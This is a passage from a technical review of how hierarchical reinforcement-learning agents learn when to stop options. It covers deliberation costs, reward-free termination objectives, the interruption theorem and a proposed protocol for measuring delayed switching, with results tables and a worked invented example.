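With two equally good options, this does little harm, because each looks better half the time and the upward and downward pushes on β nearly cancel. With more options, at least one rival is likely to look better by chance. Suppose four options are equally good, each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the policy over options picks whichever looks best. Without a cost, the average apparent shortfall is about 0.0103. The opportunity cost reduces the average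 upward push on β by only about a fifth, to roughly 0.0084. At the usual step size, β would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 6,300 visits instead of 5,200. A fixed margin of just over 0.01 would stop the drift.

The designer could add such a margin to the learned cost. The margin would have to exceed the noise, or match the real cost of a decision if there is one, so the designer would still face part of the problem of choosing η. Neither the flexible cost nor the opportunity cost accounts for the real cost of deciding or the size of the model's errors, the two quantities that determine the best stopping probability in *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL*.

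### Shorter paths in Four Rooms

The table adds results for the flexible and opportunity costs to Ammoura and colleagues' results for no cost and fixed costs. The figures are again averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations given for the number of steps.

| Method | Steps to the goal | Discounted return | Stops | Switches | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 0.794 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
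| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 0.777 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 0.777 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Flexible | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 0.623 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 0.843 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The opportunity-cost agent took 28% fewer steps than the agent without a cost. A standard test for a difference between two averages gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this comparison and about 0.003 for the comparison with η = 0.01. The improvement is probably real, although ten seeds is a small sample.

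It is less clear that the agent improved by holding on to its options. Dividing the number of steps by the number of switches plus one gives the approximate length of a run with the same option, even if the agent stopped and picked that option again during the run. This length is 3.2 steps for both the opportunity-cost agent and the agent without a cost, and 4.9 steps with a fixed cost of 0.01. The opportunity cost doubled the recorded duration mainly by removing stops after which the agent would have picked the same option again, and those stops do not affect its movements.

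The shorter paths must therefore come from better sub-policies or better choices among them. This experiment lacks the always-stop control that Liu and Jing used, which would help separate the effect of stopping from that of the changed values.

The flexible cost's poor result is weak evidence about duration-based penalties in general, because the starting penalty of 1 was badly matched to the rewards in Four Rooms. A smaller numerator might have done much better.

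### Pinball after the goal or the obstacles change

In Pinball, Ammoura and colleagues let each agent learn for 250 episodes and then either moved the goal or changed the obstacles for another 250. An episode succeeded if the ball reached the goal within 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for the three agents with a discount factor of 0.999, again with the standard deviation over ten seeds.

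| Period | Fixed, η = 0.02 | Flexible | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 episodes | 92.6 ± 10.2 | 95.3 ± 3.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| Goal moved, next 10 episodes | 18.0 ± 38.2 | 15.0 ± 26.8 | 52.0 ± 27.4 |
| Goal moved, all 250 episodes | 87.8 ± 6.3 | 89.3 ± 11.0 | 96.8 ± 3.7 |
| Obstacles changed, next 10 episodes | 87.0 ± 30.9 | 74.0 ± 31.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Obstacles changed, all 250 episodes | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 96.1 ± 7.3 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |

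The most striking difference is in the success rates just after the goal moved, 52% against 18% and 15%. The spreads are large. Each seed's score over ten episodes must be a multiple of 10%, so a result of 18.0 ± 38.2 across ten seeds can only come from eight zeros, one 80% and one 100%. Eight of the fixed-cost agents therefore failed every episode at first, while the other two adapted almost immediately. All ten seeds of each agent in the table eventually recovered, meaning that they succeeded in at least 90% of some run of 20 episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fixed-cost agent also scored 18% at first, but two of its seeds never recovered.

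Ammoura and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to the falling cost. When the goal moves, the options that led to the old goal lose value, their lead over other options shrinks, and the penalty for stopping them shrinks with it. This can explain the result only if the code rescaled the rewards. Otherwise, the fixed cost of 0.02 was already negligible beside the goal reward of 10,000, and a shrinking cost could not make the agent stop an option sooner than the fixed cost did.

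Ammoura and colleagues probably trained on the raw rewards. Their rewards and learning rates match those in Bacon and colleagues' Pinball experiment. Their paper also gives returns in raw points and mentions no rescaling of rewards, whereas *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* reports its rescaling.

In that case the flexible cost was negligible too, because it never exceeds 1, which is the penalty for a single step without thrust. This would explain why the flexible and fixed agents did about equally well after the goal moved. The opportunity cost grows with the values, so it was probably the only one of the three large enough to matter. If so, the agent with the strongest penalty on stopping adapted fastest, which gives little support to the idea that strong commitment slows adaptation.

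Ammoura and colleagues give no option durations for Pinball, so it is unclear whether the opportunity cost lengthened options there. They also left out the agent without a cost because they wanted to compare deliberation costs with one another, so the results don't show whether a cost of 0.02 had any effect.

Skill before the change may account for some of the difference. During the first 250 episodes, the opportunity-cost agent averaged 866 steps per episode, compared with 1,458 for the fixed-cost agent and 1,188 for the flexible one. An agent that already steers the ball better has an advantage in finding a new goal, regardless of how it stops its options. A fairer test would start the agents at equal skill and include fixed costs large enough to make options last.

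Changing the obstacles was a much milder test. Ammoura and colleagues blocked the route that the agents had learned, and the fixed-cost agents scored 87.0 ± 30.9. The only ten scores that fit this result are six of 100%, three of 90% and one of zero. Nine of the ten agents therefore adapted almost at once, and the one failed seed accounts for most of the gap to the opportunity-cost agent's perfect score. The flexible agent scored lower, at 74%, but its cost was also tiny compared with the rewards, so too much commitment is an unlikely cause.

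## Stopping rules trained without a penalty

The penalties described so far all adjust a comparison between the running option's value and the values of its alternatives. A designer can instead drop that comparison and train β on a different objective, such as ending each option in a predictable place. This removes the need for a deliberation cost η, but the task reward affects the stopping rule only through the sub-policies' behaviour.

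### Ending in a predictable place

In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that options are useful mainly because they compress information. If an option almost always ends in the north doorway, a planner can treat it as a single jump there instead of considering many possible outcomes. They therefore train β to minimise the entropy of the option's end state, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the option always ends in the same state. The sub-policies still learn from the task reward.

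The agent needs a model of where each option ends. Let F(e|s) be the probability that an option running in state s eventually stops in state e. The option either stops in s or moves on, so

F(e|s) = β(s)·1[e = s] + (1 − β(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s) F(e|s′),

where 1[e = s] equals 1 if e is s and 0 otherwise, and p(s′|s) is the probability that the option's next move leads to s′. This has the same form as the equation for a value function, so the agent can learn F from experience as a critic learns values. Averaging F(e|s) over the states where the option starts gives F(e), the overall share of runs that end in e. The entropy to minimise is −Σ F(e) ln F(e).

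If β is a sigmoid with a separate weight for each state, the average update to the weight in s is proportional to

F(s) · [ln F(s) − Σₑ F(e|s) ln F(e)].

The bracket is positive if s is a more common end state than the states where the option typically ends after reaching s. Training then raises β in s. Otherwise, training lowers β in s, and the option continues towards a more common end state.

#### A three-state example

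In an example with three cells in a row, A, M and B, an untrained option moves to a random neighbouring cell, so from A or B it can only move to M. The option starts equally often in each cell, and the model includes the starting cell among the places where the option can stop.

| Starting β | Share of runs ending in A, M, B | First update to β in A, M, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every cell | 28%, 44%, 28% | Down, up, down |
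| 0.9 in A, 0.5 in M and B | 44%, 31%, 25% | Up, down, down |

In the first row, the bracket is +0.157 for M and −0.157 for A and B. With a step size of 0.25, the first update raises β in M from 0.5 to about 0.504 and lowers it in A and B to about 0.497. The entropy starts at 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely end states. By the time β has fallen to 0.1 in A and B, at least 85% of runs end in M and the entropy is at most 0.53.

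The second row has the same cells and the same moves, but training now favours A because β happened to start higher there. Any single end state minimises the objective equally well. The calculation doesn't use the reward, so both updates would be unchanged if the goal were next to B.

Harutyunyan and colleagues ran a similar test with three states, one of which attracted the option with adjustable strength. Stopping became concentrated only in that state, unless β started too low there. A simpler objective, which just raised β wherever the option often ended, drove β to 1 in two of the states.

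Their full update has a second term that corrects for the starting state. The example omits this term because, with exact values, it averages to zero over all starts. In their experiments, however, neither term worked well without the other. One likely reason is that their algorithm estimates F(e) from every state along a run, not just the starting states.

The method also assumes that every option eventually stops. An option that never stops has no end state, so its F is zero everywhere and the formula gives it an entropy of zero, the best possible value. Training did not produce such options in the paper's tests, but the paper describes guaranteeing that options stop as an open problem.

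### Comparison with the deliberation cost

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared their agent with Harb and colleagues' penalised agent in a version of Four Rooms where the agents saw the maze as an image from above. The goal moved among eight fixed places every 20 episodes. The option values could depend on the current goal, but the sub-policies and termination functions could not.

The penalised agent's termination probability β tended to be 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. The agent trained without a penalty learned better throughout training, and its options mostly stopped in small regions, though some had more than one.

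The paper plots a learning curve for every run, with a bold line for each agent's average over all settings and seeds. The settings varied the deliberation cost η for the penalised agent and the learning rate of β for the Termination Critic. The paper gives no numerical scores and does not list the values of η it tried, so a few bad values could have pulled down the penalised agent's average. The plot supports the claim that the Termination Critic is easier to tune, but does not show that it beats a penalised agent with a good η.

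The task also put the penalised agent at a disadvantage, because its β had to be the same for all eight goals. Suppose an option is the best choice for two goals and 0.05 worse than the alternative for the other six, and it runs equally often under each. Its average advantage is −0.0375. An η of 0.02 pushes β towards 1 under every goal, and an η of 0.05 pushes it towards 0. In practice the option would run more often under the goals it suits, but the example shows how a small change in η could move β from one extreme to the other. A termination function that took the goal as an input could have a different β for each goal.

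A separate test measured how much options help a planner that can also use single moves. The score was the average value of the planner's behaviour over its first ten sweeps and all possible goals. Sets of four hand-built options generally scored higher when their end states were more predictable. The penalised agent's options scored only slightly higher than single moves alone, while the Termination Critic's options did about as well as the better sets of options aimed at random goals.

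This is reasonable evidence that predictable options help with planning, but the hand-built options stopped near places their sub-policies were already heading for. An option that wanders and always stops in one arbitrary cell would also have low entropy, and the test provides little evidence about whether such an option would help.

Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020) left the Termination Critic out of their comparison in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options* because they could not reliably reproduce its results with their own implementation.

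### Keeping options different from one another

Predictability applies to each option separately, so four options that all end in the same doorway satisfy it perfectly. Kanagawa and Kaneko instead maximise the mutual information between the option and its end state, given where it started. This measures how much knowing the end state reduces uncertainty about which option was running. For two equally common options, it is zero if both end in the same doorway and ln 2, or about 0.69, if each always ends in its own doorway.

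Their agent trains a classifier to guess the option from its start and end states. For a state s that the option passed through on its way to e, the update to β has the sign of

ln p(o|start, s) − ln p(o|start, e).

Suppose the classifier assigns the option a probability of 0.9 if the option ends in the doorway and 0.5 if it ends mid-room. After a run that ends in the doorway, the difference in log probability for the mid-room cell is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, so the termination probability β falls there. Classifying among a few options is also easier than estimating probabilities over a large state space, as the Termination Critic must.

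Most earlier methods that train skills to be distinguishable avoid the stopping problem by running each skill for a fixed number of steps, as Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey.

Kanagawa and Kaneko tested exploration in a Four Rooms grid with two nearby goals worth 1 point each and a distant one worth 2. Over ten trials, their agent found the distant goal most of the time. Two option-critic agents found it occasionally, and an agent without options never did. In a continuous version with a simulated robot, their method found the best goal in four of five trials.

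The stopping objective made no visible difference to adaptation when goals changed. In a billiards task, the agent had to push a ball into one of four goals, which moved every million steps. The new method adapted to every change, but so did an option-critic agent with the ordinary termination update and all of the paper's other improvements. The method also has its own constants to tune, because it needed a bonus for keeping β away from 0 and 1 and, on the robot tasks, a limit on the size of each update. In the continuous Four Rooms task, it did significantly worse with eight options than with two, four or six.

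Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, train termination using how the options behave rather than where they end. They measure how much the options' action probabilities differ in each state, then rescale this measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to get D(s). Training maximises the average of β(s,o)D(s), which raises the termination probability β where the options differ more than average and lowers it where they differ less.

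This makes some sense, because if all the options would make the same move, the agent loses little by keeping the current one. But D only measures how diverse the options are in one state compared with the others. If the raw diversity in three states is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the rescaled values are about −0.8, −0.6 and +1.4. Raw values of 2.2, 2.3 and 3.0 give the same result, so training would still discourage stopping in the first two states, even though the options behave very differently there.

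Kamat and Precup moved the goal in Four Rooms after 1,000 episodes. Their agent recovered faster than option-critic, with a gap of almost 70 steps, averaged over 300 runs with four options. They tuned both agents for this test. The two agents had learned at nearly the same speed before the change, so a head start probably does not explain the difference.

On simulated robots and 3D mazes, their agent usually finished ahead of option-critic but learned more slowly at first. The plots show averages over 20 seeds with error bars of only half a standard deviation, so the results look less variable than they were. In a T-shaped maze, after they removed the goal the agent had visited most, option-critic recovered better at first, but their agent later overtook it.

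The reward in the standard robot tasks also included a diversity bonus, with a weight between 0.2 and 0.7 depending on the task. At 0.7, the task reward keeps only 30% of its original weight. The designer doesn't have to set η but does have to set this weight, which changes what the sub-policies learn.

Neither paper lists a deliberation cost in its option-critic settings, so their results are weak evidence about how these objectives compare with a penalty.

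### Learning as if options stopped at other times

*Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* aims to keep the fast learning that long options allow without letting them limit the final behaviour. Harutyunyan and colleagues let options run with one stopping probability, ζ, while the agent learns their values as if they stopped with another, β. With ζ = 0 and β = 1, for example, the agent follows each option to its natural end but learns the values it would get by choosing an option again at every step.

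Their algorithm, Q(β), corrects for the mismatch by reducing the weight of later experience. Each further step multiplies that weight by

1 − β + βμ(o|s),

in addition to the usual discount, where μ(o|s) is again the probability of picking the running option. With β = 1 and μ = 0.95, experience five steps later still has a weight of 0.77. With μ = 0.05, the weight is down to 0.0025 after two steps. Long runs therefore teach the agent much more when it would have chosen the same option anyway.

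In a test on a chain of 19 states, the agent had to learn the values of two options that led to opposite ends. Q(β) became more efficient as the options ran longer, while the ordinary method became less efficient. In the grid with penalties along its borders, only Q(β) improved past the plateau where agents let every option run into a border. In Pinball, however, an ordinary agent that trained with long options and stopped them early only during evaluation did about as well as Q(β).

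In all these tests, the designer has to supply the options, so Q(β) changes how the agent learns from them without training β itself. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest preventing collapse by doing the reverse, learning values as if options lasted longer than they do, but they expect learning to be less efficient this way.

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly separates execution from learning. The agent runs options until they stop but learns its upper-level values for a different way of executing them. The Four Rooms version still adds a deliberation term to the termination update, so the separation did not remove the penalty there.

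### Stopping rules from recorded behaviour

Sometimes an agent has to learn skills before its task is known, so it has no Q or V to compare. *NBDI* (2025) proposes stopping skills in states where the state-action combination is novel, using demonstrations that are not tied to a task. To motivate this, the paper marks where stopping would have increased an option's value in a small maze with three different goals. These places were often crossroads, where several actions make sense. Novelty is therefore meant to replace the advantage that the agent can't compute, and it will mislead the agent wherever it doesn't match that advantage.

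In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) start with a network that has learned to predict the actions of expert agents. They freeze it and train a second network to steer its internal activity and control when to switch from one steering signal to the next. The second network learns by predicting the experts' actions, without any reward. In a grid world and a task with a simulated four-legged robot, it learned to keep one signal while the agent headed for a subgoal and then switch. Reinforcement learning over these signals solved tasks with rare rewards on which standard fine-tuning failed. The timing of the switches is learned from the experts' behaviour, so it may not suit a new task that calls for changing course at other points.

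### When to use a penalty and when to avoid one

Suppose an agent in Four Rooms is following an option that always stops at a doorway seven moves ahead, and the goal moves to a cell three moves behind the agent. If no moves fail, turning back at once is worth 0.99², or 0.98. Continuing to the doorway and then returning takes 17 moves and is worth 0.85. The advantage of continuing is therefore −0.13, so a penalised agent with η = 0.02 would receive updates that raise β. The predictability objective does not depend on the goal's location, so β can stay near 0 all the way to the doorway unless the sub-policy itself learns a different route.

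In a maze where the agent can undo every move, an option with L moves left can delay the agent by at most 2L moves, so this loss is at most V(1 − γ²ᴸ). For seven moves, that limit is the 0.13 in the example. There is no such limit if the option fails to reach its usual end state or does something the agent cannot undo. A timeout helps with the first problem. Klissarov and colleagues give an example of a rule that always stops at the subgoal and stops with probability 1/H at each step elsewhere, so a stuck option lasts H steps on average.

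A reward-free stopping rule makes most sense when the same options will serve many goals, when an agent will plan with them, or when the task is still unknown. A β trained on value without the goal as an input works least well under these same conditions. The options should be short enough, or their effects reversible enough, that finishing one that no longer helps does little harm.

A penalty is better when deciding has a measurable cost, because neither predictability nor diversity accounts for it. A penalty also suits a single task where changing course late loses a lot of reward, since a shortfall in task value still pushes β up. The opportunity cost of Ammoura and colleagues also ties β to task value, without a hand-set η. If the designer wants long options only to speed up learning, Q(β) is worth trying first, because the final agent can then stop its options as often as the task requires.

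## Measuring how slowly a committed agent gives up a bad option

After choosing a penalty, a designer still has to check how long the trained agent keeps an option once a better one becomes available. The delay is easy to record, but it can have four different causes, and lowering η does not fix all of them.

### Four causes of delay

The penalty itself delays switching when the running option's shortfall is smaller than the margin. Further training will not shorten this delay, because the agent is doing what the designer's objective rewards.

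Once the shortfall exceeds the margin, the update raises β, but only very slowly if long training has pushed β close to 0, an effect called saturation.

The critic's values can also be out of date. An option that led to the old goal looks good until the critic learns otherwise, and neighbouring cells can slow this learning by keeping each other's estimates high. Suppose the goal disappears, and in each of two adjacent cells the move that looks best leads to the other. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a critic step size of 0.5, each update lowers an estimate by only half a per cent, so halving it takes about 138 updates per cell. As long as the old option seems best, a penalty keeps pushing its β down.

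Finally, an agent that rarely ends its current option has few chances to try others, because, as Kamat and Precup point out, all other options are inactive while one runs. With the four options and 1% exploration that Ammoura and colleagues used in Four Rooms, a random pick selects any particular alternative in 0.25% of choices. That happens about once in 4,000 steps if β is 0.1 everywhere, and about once in 40,000 if β is 0.01. At the lower β, the alternative also runs for longer once picked, so the agent may get a similar amount of experience with it in total, but later and in fewer separate attempts. In the extreme case, the stopping rule that Liu and Jing analysed can block a better option forever.

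### How long a saturated β takes to recover

The following is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes a separate weight for each cell, the usual termination step size of 0.25, and an option whose shortfall exceeds the margin by 0.1. With η = 0.02 and a reselection value of 0.85, that option wastes about 15 moves, so it is a serious mistake. Starting from β₀, and writing R for (1 − β₀)/β₀, the number of updates needed to raise β to 0.5 is about

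(2 ln R + R − 1/R) / (0.25 × 0.1).

| Starting β | Updates in that cell to reach 0.5 | Mean wait for a stop if β stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 530 | 10 steps |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 100 steps |
| 0.001 | 40,500 | 1,000 steps |

For small β, R dominates the formula, so dividing β by ten makes recovery take roughly ten times as long. The step size matters just as much. Kamat and Precup used 0.1 for their option-critic agent in Four Rooms, which would raise the first two figures to about 1,330 and 10,800 updates.

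The last column assumes the same β in every cell. It shows that the agent will probably stop the option by chance long before β recovers. After 100 updates from 0.01, β has only reached about 0.0102, but by then the agent has stopped the option once on average. If the policy over options already prefers the rival, one stop is enough to make the agent switch.

After the switch, the old option's termination function β stays near 0 because the option is no longer running and β receives no more updates. Whenever exploration picks the old option again, the agent follows it for about 100 steps instead of 10. An evaluator who records only the first switch would miss these long runs.

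Short episodes also hide the problem. The 14-move walk across Four Rooms includes 13 chances to terminate the option, so with β at 0.01 the agent completes 88% of such walks without terminating it. But the policy over options chooses again at the start of the next episode and can drop the option then. Saturation is therefore most harmful in tasks that have long episodes or aren't divided into episodes.

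### What goal-relocation tests measure

Bacon and colleagues moved the goal from the east doorway of Four Rooms to a random cell in the lower-right room after 1,000 episodes. All the agents had learned at similar rates until then. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than an actor-critic and SARSA, which learns a value for each move. Both of those agents used single moves instead of options.

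This is good evidence that the whole agent recovered faster, but it does not show how quickly the agent gave up any one option, because the learning curves plot steps per episode. An agent can shorten its path without dropping the old option, because training can redirect that option's sub-policy towards the new goal. It can also drop the old option immediately and still recover slowly if none of its other options leads towards that goal.

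The goal's new position also gave the agent little reason to give up some options. The east doorway opens into the lower-right room, so an agent starting in the upper-right room still had to go to that doorway first. An option that led to the old goal remained useful until the agent reached the doorway.

It is also unclear whether the agent had much commitment to give up. Bacon and colleagues describe a margin only for their Atari games, and the Four Rooms options that Ammoura and colleagues trained without a penalty nearly collapsed.

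Policy necrosis, the lock-in of sub-policies that Liu and Jing identified, could also explain the faster recovery. The actor-critic without options used the same softmax temperature of 0.001, so it probably locked onto its moves too. This would do much more harm after the goal changed than before, because the moves suited the old goal. Extra options compensate for such lock-in, so they would speed up recovery even if every option stopped after one step.

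Later tests changed the task in other ways, with mixed results. Kamat and Precup raised a hurdle in front of a simulated running robot partway through training, and an agent without options recovered faster than option-critic. In *Options of Interest*, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) trained agents to learn where each option is worth choosing. They placed agents in a T-shaped maze with two equally rewarding goals, then removed the goal visited most. The new method lost less performance than ordinary option-critic and recovered fully, while an agent without options did not recover in the time allowed. In another test, they reversed the direction in which a simulated robot earned reward. The agent without options had performed best before the change but did worse than the new method afterward.

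Those experiments compared ways of choosing or ending options and did not vary a deliberation cost. Ammoura and colleagues compared deliberation costs after moving the goal in Pinball, but their fixed cost was probably negligible relative to the rewards. None of these studies measured how long an agent kept an option after it had become the wrong one.

### Timing a change of option in a taxi game

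*Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination* (Han, Böhmer and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring this directly. Its agent drives a taxi on a grid, and each option takes the taxi towards a nearby landmark. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a passenger and loses 0.01 for every step. Stopping is an extra choice with a penalty, δ, so the agent stops when the best option's value exceeds the current option's value by more than δ. The agent has no separate β that could saturate.

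They tested trained agents by placing an extra passenger near the taxi partway through each of 100 episodes and counting the steps until the agent changed option. The passenger appeared on the agent's map, so the critic could respond without further learning. The margin is therefore the most likely cause of any delay in the agent trained with a deliberation cost. The last column below shows the ordinary rate of option changes near a passenger, measured in a separate test with several taxis.

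| When the agent can stop | Changed option on the next step | Mean steps to a change | Ordinary changes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, free of charge | 77% | 1.15 | 57.9% |
| At every step, at a price | 63% | 1.61 | 28.1% |
| Only when the option ends by itself | 3% | 6.86 | 10.9% |

The deliberation cost delayed the change by only about half a step, while agents that had to finish their options took more than five steps longer. But some of these changes would have happened without the extra passenger. An agent that changes option on 57.9% of steps takes only 1.7 steps on average to make its next change. The agent with the deliberation cost would be expected to take 3.6 steps but took 1.61, so it seems to have reacted to the passenger. The agent that has to finish its options can't react at once, yet it took 6.86 steps against an expected 9.2. The two tests therefore differ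 too much for a precise correction. Running the same episodes without the extra passenger would have allowed one.

Han and colleagues do not report the deliberation cost used in this test, though they used 0.1 and 0.15 elsewhere. They also counted any change of option, whether or not the new option was better.

In their reward comparisons, agents with a deliberation cost of 0.1 earned more than agents with a deliberation cost of zero in all eight settings, scoring 7.89 against 6.58 in one taxi task. They attribute this to predictability, because each taxi broadcasts its current option to the others. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the agents with the higher deliberation cost also did better in all three taxi settings when the broadcasts were off. In these tasks, agents with a moderate deliberation cost seem to have gained more from steadier behaviour than they lost by reacting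 more slowly.

### A test that separates the causes

Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey that a hierarchical agent may have to learn its sub-policies, stopping rules and upper-level policy at the same time, and they call for better ways to measure the resulting instability. The following protocol measures that instability for late abandonment. It combines parts of the experiments above, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

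1. Train agents with several penalties scaled to the typical gap between option values, for example a fifth of it, the whole gap and twice the gap. Add two controls, one with η = 0 and one with β fixed at 1.

2. Choose changes that make a known rival better, and establish the moment at which this happens without using the agent's own critic. On a grid, the evaluator can calculate exact values. Elsewhere, repeated simulations from the same state will do. The comparison should use the rival's actual sub-policy, because a rival with a locked-in wrong move may not be better at all.

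3. Copy each agent just before the change, including the state of its random number generator, as Liu and Jing did in their exploration experiment. Expose one copy to the change and let the other continue without it. The second copy shows how often the agent would have switched anyway.

4. Test a frozen agent that can observe the change. This requires training with the goal's position as an input, then switching off all learning and moving the goal in the middle of an episode. Any delay must come from what the agent has already learned, such as a tolerated shortfall or a low β.

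5. Test a learning agent that cannot observe the change. Here the goal moves without any signal in the input, so the agent has to discover the change through its rewards, and all four causes can contribute.

6. Measure the delay from the moment the rival becomes better to the first switch to it. For the learning agent, also record when the switch becomes lasting. Runs in which the agent never switches should count as longer than the test, since leaving them out would make the most committed agents look quick.

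7. Measure the return lost during the delay. In another copy, force the switch at the moment the rival becomes better, and subtract the original agent's task return from this copy's. Under the full-cost rule, the penalties have to stay out of both figures.

8. Report option duration and success rate beside the delay. An agent with collapsed options will switch quickly, and an agent that never learned the task may have no good option to switch to.

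On a small grid, the frozen test needs no sampling, because the exact calculation Liu and Jing used for the number of steps to the goal also gives the expected delay. The results then vary only between training seeds.

If the delay is long, a log of the critic's values, β and the options that ran can help identify the cause. Changing only the suspected cause in a copy of the agent then tests the diagnosis.

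| Cause | What the log shows during the delay | Change that should shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | The rival looks better, but by less than η | Continue training with η = 0 |
| Saturated β | The rival looks better by more than η, but β is near 0 | Reset β to 0.5 |
| Outdated values | The old option still looks better, although the rival has run often since the change | Retrain the critic on new experience before testing again |
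| Too few trials | The old option still looks better, and the rival has hardly run since the change | Force the agent to try the rival now and then |

One cause of the delay can produce another. A low termination probability β keeps the agent from trying the rival option, so its estimate of that option's value stays out of date. Resetting β may therefore also correct the value estimates, and the reductions in delay from changing each cause separately need not add up to the whole delay.

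### From an invented result to a verdict

Suppose a designer runs this protocol in a maze like Four Rooms, where an ordinary episode takes about 18 moves. The typical gap between options is 0.05, and the designer has measured that each choice of option lowers the return by 0.01. The figures below are invented, and we assume the differences between agents are much larger than the variation between seeds.

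The frozen agents face two kinds of change when the reselection value is 0.85. In the small change, a rival option becomes one move shorter, which is worth about 0.0085. In the reversal, the goal moves behind the agent, so each further move with the old option adds two moves to the journey. The last column comes from learning agents that cannot see the goal move.

| Agent | Success | Mean duration | Switched after small change | Moves before switching after reversal | Return lost after reversal | Episodes to a lasting switch |
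|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | 99% | 1.0 | 96% | 0.0 | 0.000 | 40 |
| η = 0 | 99% | 1.5 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.003 | 42 |
| η = 0.01 | 99% | 8.4 | 7% | 0.3 | 0.005 | 55 |
| η = 0.05 | 99% | 9.0 | 2% | 2.1 | 0.034 | 210 |
| η = 0.1 | 97% | 12.8 | 1% | 5.6 | 0.085 | 600 |

The agent with η = 0.01 is usefully persistent. It usually ignores the small change, which is correct because switching would incur a penalty of 0.01 for a gain of 0.0085. After a reversal, it switches almost as fast as the agent without a penalty and loses only 0.002 more. In an ordinary episode, it makes about ten fewer choices, which avoids roughly 0.10 in penalties.

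With η = 0.05, the agent is over-committed. Like the agent with η = 0.01, it ignores the small change, and its options last hardly any longer than that agent's in ordinary episodes. After a reversal, it makes 2.1 moves in the wrong direction and loses 0.034, more than three times the cost of a choice, and it still has to make that choice when it eventually switches. Because the larger penalty gains almost nothing in ordinary episodes, this conclusion does not depend on how often the goal moves.

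The agent with η = 0.1 would rank first on duration alone, but it does worse than the agent with η = 0.01 even if the goal never moves. It makes about 0.7 fewer choices per episode, which saves 0.007, but it also reaches the goal in two fewer episodes per hundred, which loses it about 0.017.

The always-stop control provides the baseline for the last column. It has no commitment to any option but still takes 40 episodes to make a lasting switch, so a delay of that length reflects the time needed to learn about the new goal. The agent with η = 0.05 takes 210 episodes, 170 more than the control. If resetting the old option's β to 0.5 right after the change cut that total to 90, saturation and the missed trials it caused would together account for about 120 of the extra episodes. To explain the other 50, the designer would next make the agent try the rival option once per episode, and then repeat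 the test with η = 0.

Whether η = 0.01 makes an agent over-commit depends on the true deliberation cost. If it were zero, ignoring the small change would also be over-commitment, though the agent would lose less than 0.01 each time. The saving of 0.10 per episode would disappear, and the options of all five agents would be worthwhile only if they sped up learning or raised task return.

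## Deciding when a running option should be reconsidered

If an agent holds on to bad options, its designer can use interruption instead of retraining the termination function β. Interruption drops an option as soon as its value falls below the reselection value, whatever β is. This removes any delay from a trained margin or a β stuck near 0, but it depends on the values being accurate and on the comparison taking little computation.

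### The interruption theorem

Sutton and colleagues start with a policy over options and its values, Q and V, calculated for an agent that follows each option until its termination condition β ends it. They then have the agent stop option o immediately in any state s where the value of continuing it, Q(s,o), is below the value of choosing again, V(s). The agent chooses its next option with the same probabilities as before. They prove, by changing one option at a time, that the new behaviour is worth at least as much from every state, and strictly more from any state where the agent has some chance of later stopping an option this way.

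1. Suppose the agent interrupts only its first option and follows the old rules afterwards. Runs without an interruption are exactly as they were.
2. On a run that reaches a state where Q is below V, the new agent stops and gets V. The old agent would have got βV + (1 − β)Q, which is less unless β was already 1. In the Four Rooms cell where Q is 0.80 and V is 0.85, with β at 0.05, that is 0.8025 instead of 0.85.
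3. Interrupting the first option therefore never lowers the value. The same argument covers the second option, then the third, and so on until the agent interrupts throughout.

The theorem also covers an agent that interrupts only when the shortfall exceeds some margin c. Such an agent does at least as well as one that never interrupts, though it gives up part of the gain from interrupting wherever it could. The designer can change this margin at any time without retraining. If choosing again has a real cost c, and Q and V include the cost of later choices, the same proof supports interrupting when Q is below V − c.

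#### Two examples

In the navigation example, an agent crosses a continuous plane in steps of length 0.01. It has an option for each of seven landmarks, which takes it straight there from anywhere within a certain distance. Every step has a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the best route is the one with the fewest steps. An agent that finishes every option needs 600 steps. With interruption, it turns towards the next landmark as soon as switching has a higher value than continuing, which cuts the corners and reduces the total to 474 steps. The best possible route takes 425, so interruption removes 72% of the extra steps without any new planning.

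The second example shows that finishing an option can waste time when the object being controlled has momentum. A mass has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option stops it at position 1, and the other, which can start anywhere beyond 0.5, stops it at 2. Completing the first option means braking almost to a standstill halfway, and the trip takes over 200 steps. Interrupting the first option lets the second take over while the mass is still moving, which shortens the trip to 121 steps.

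#### What the guarantee assumes

Sutton and colleagues call interruption "nearly free" because checking a few stored values takes far less work than computing them. That holds for the Atari agents described earlier, but not for an agent that has to run a simulator to find another option's value.

If the policy over options always takes the best option, an agent that can interrupt options behaves like one that chooses again at every step, except when options tie. It continues an option only while no other looks better. This is harmless when the values are accurate, and long options still help by making the values quicker to compute.

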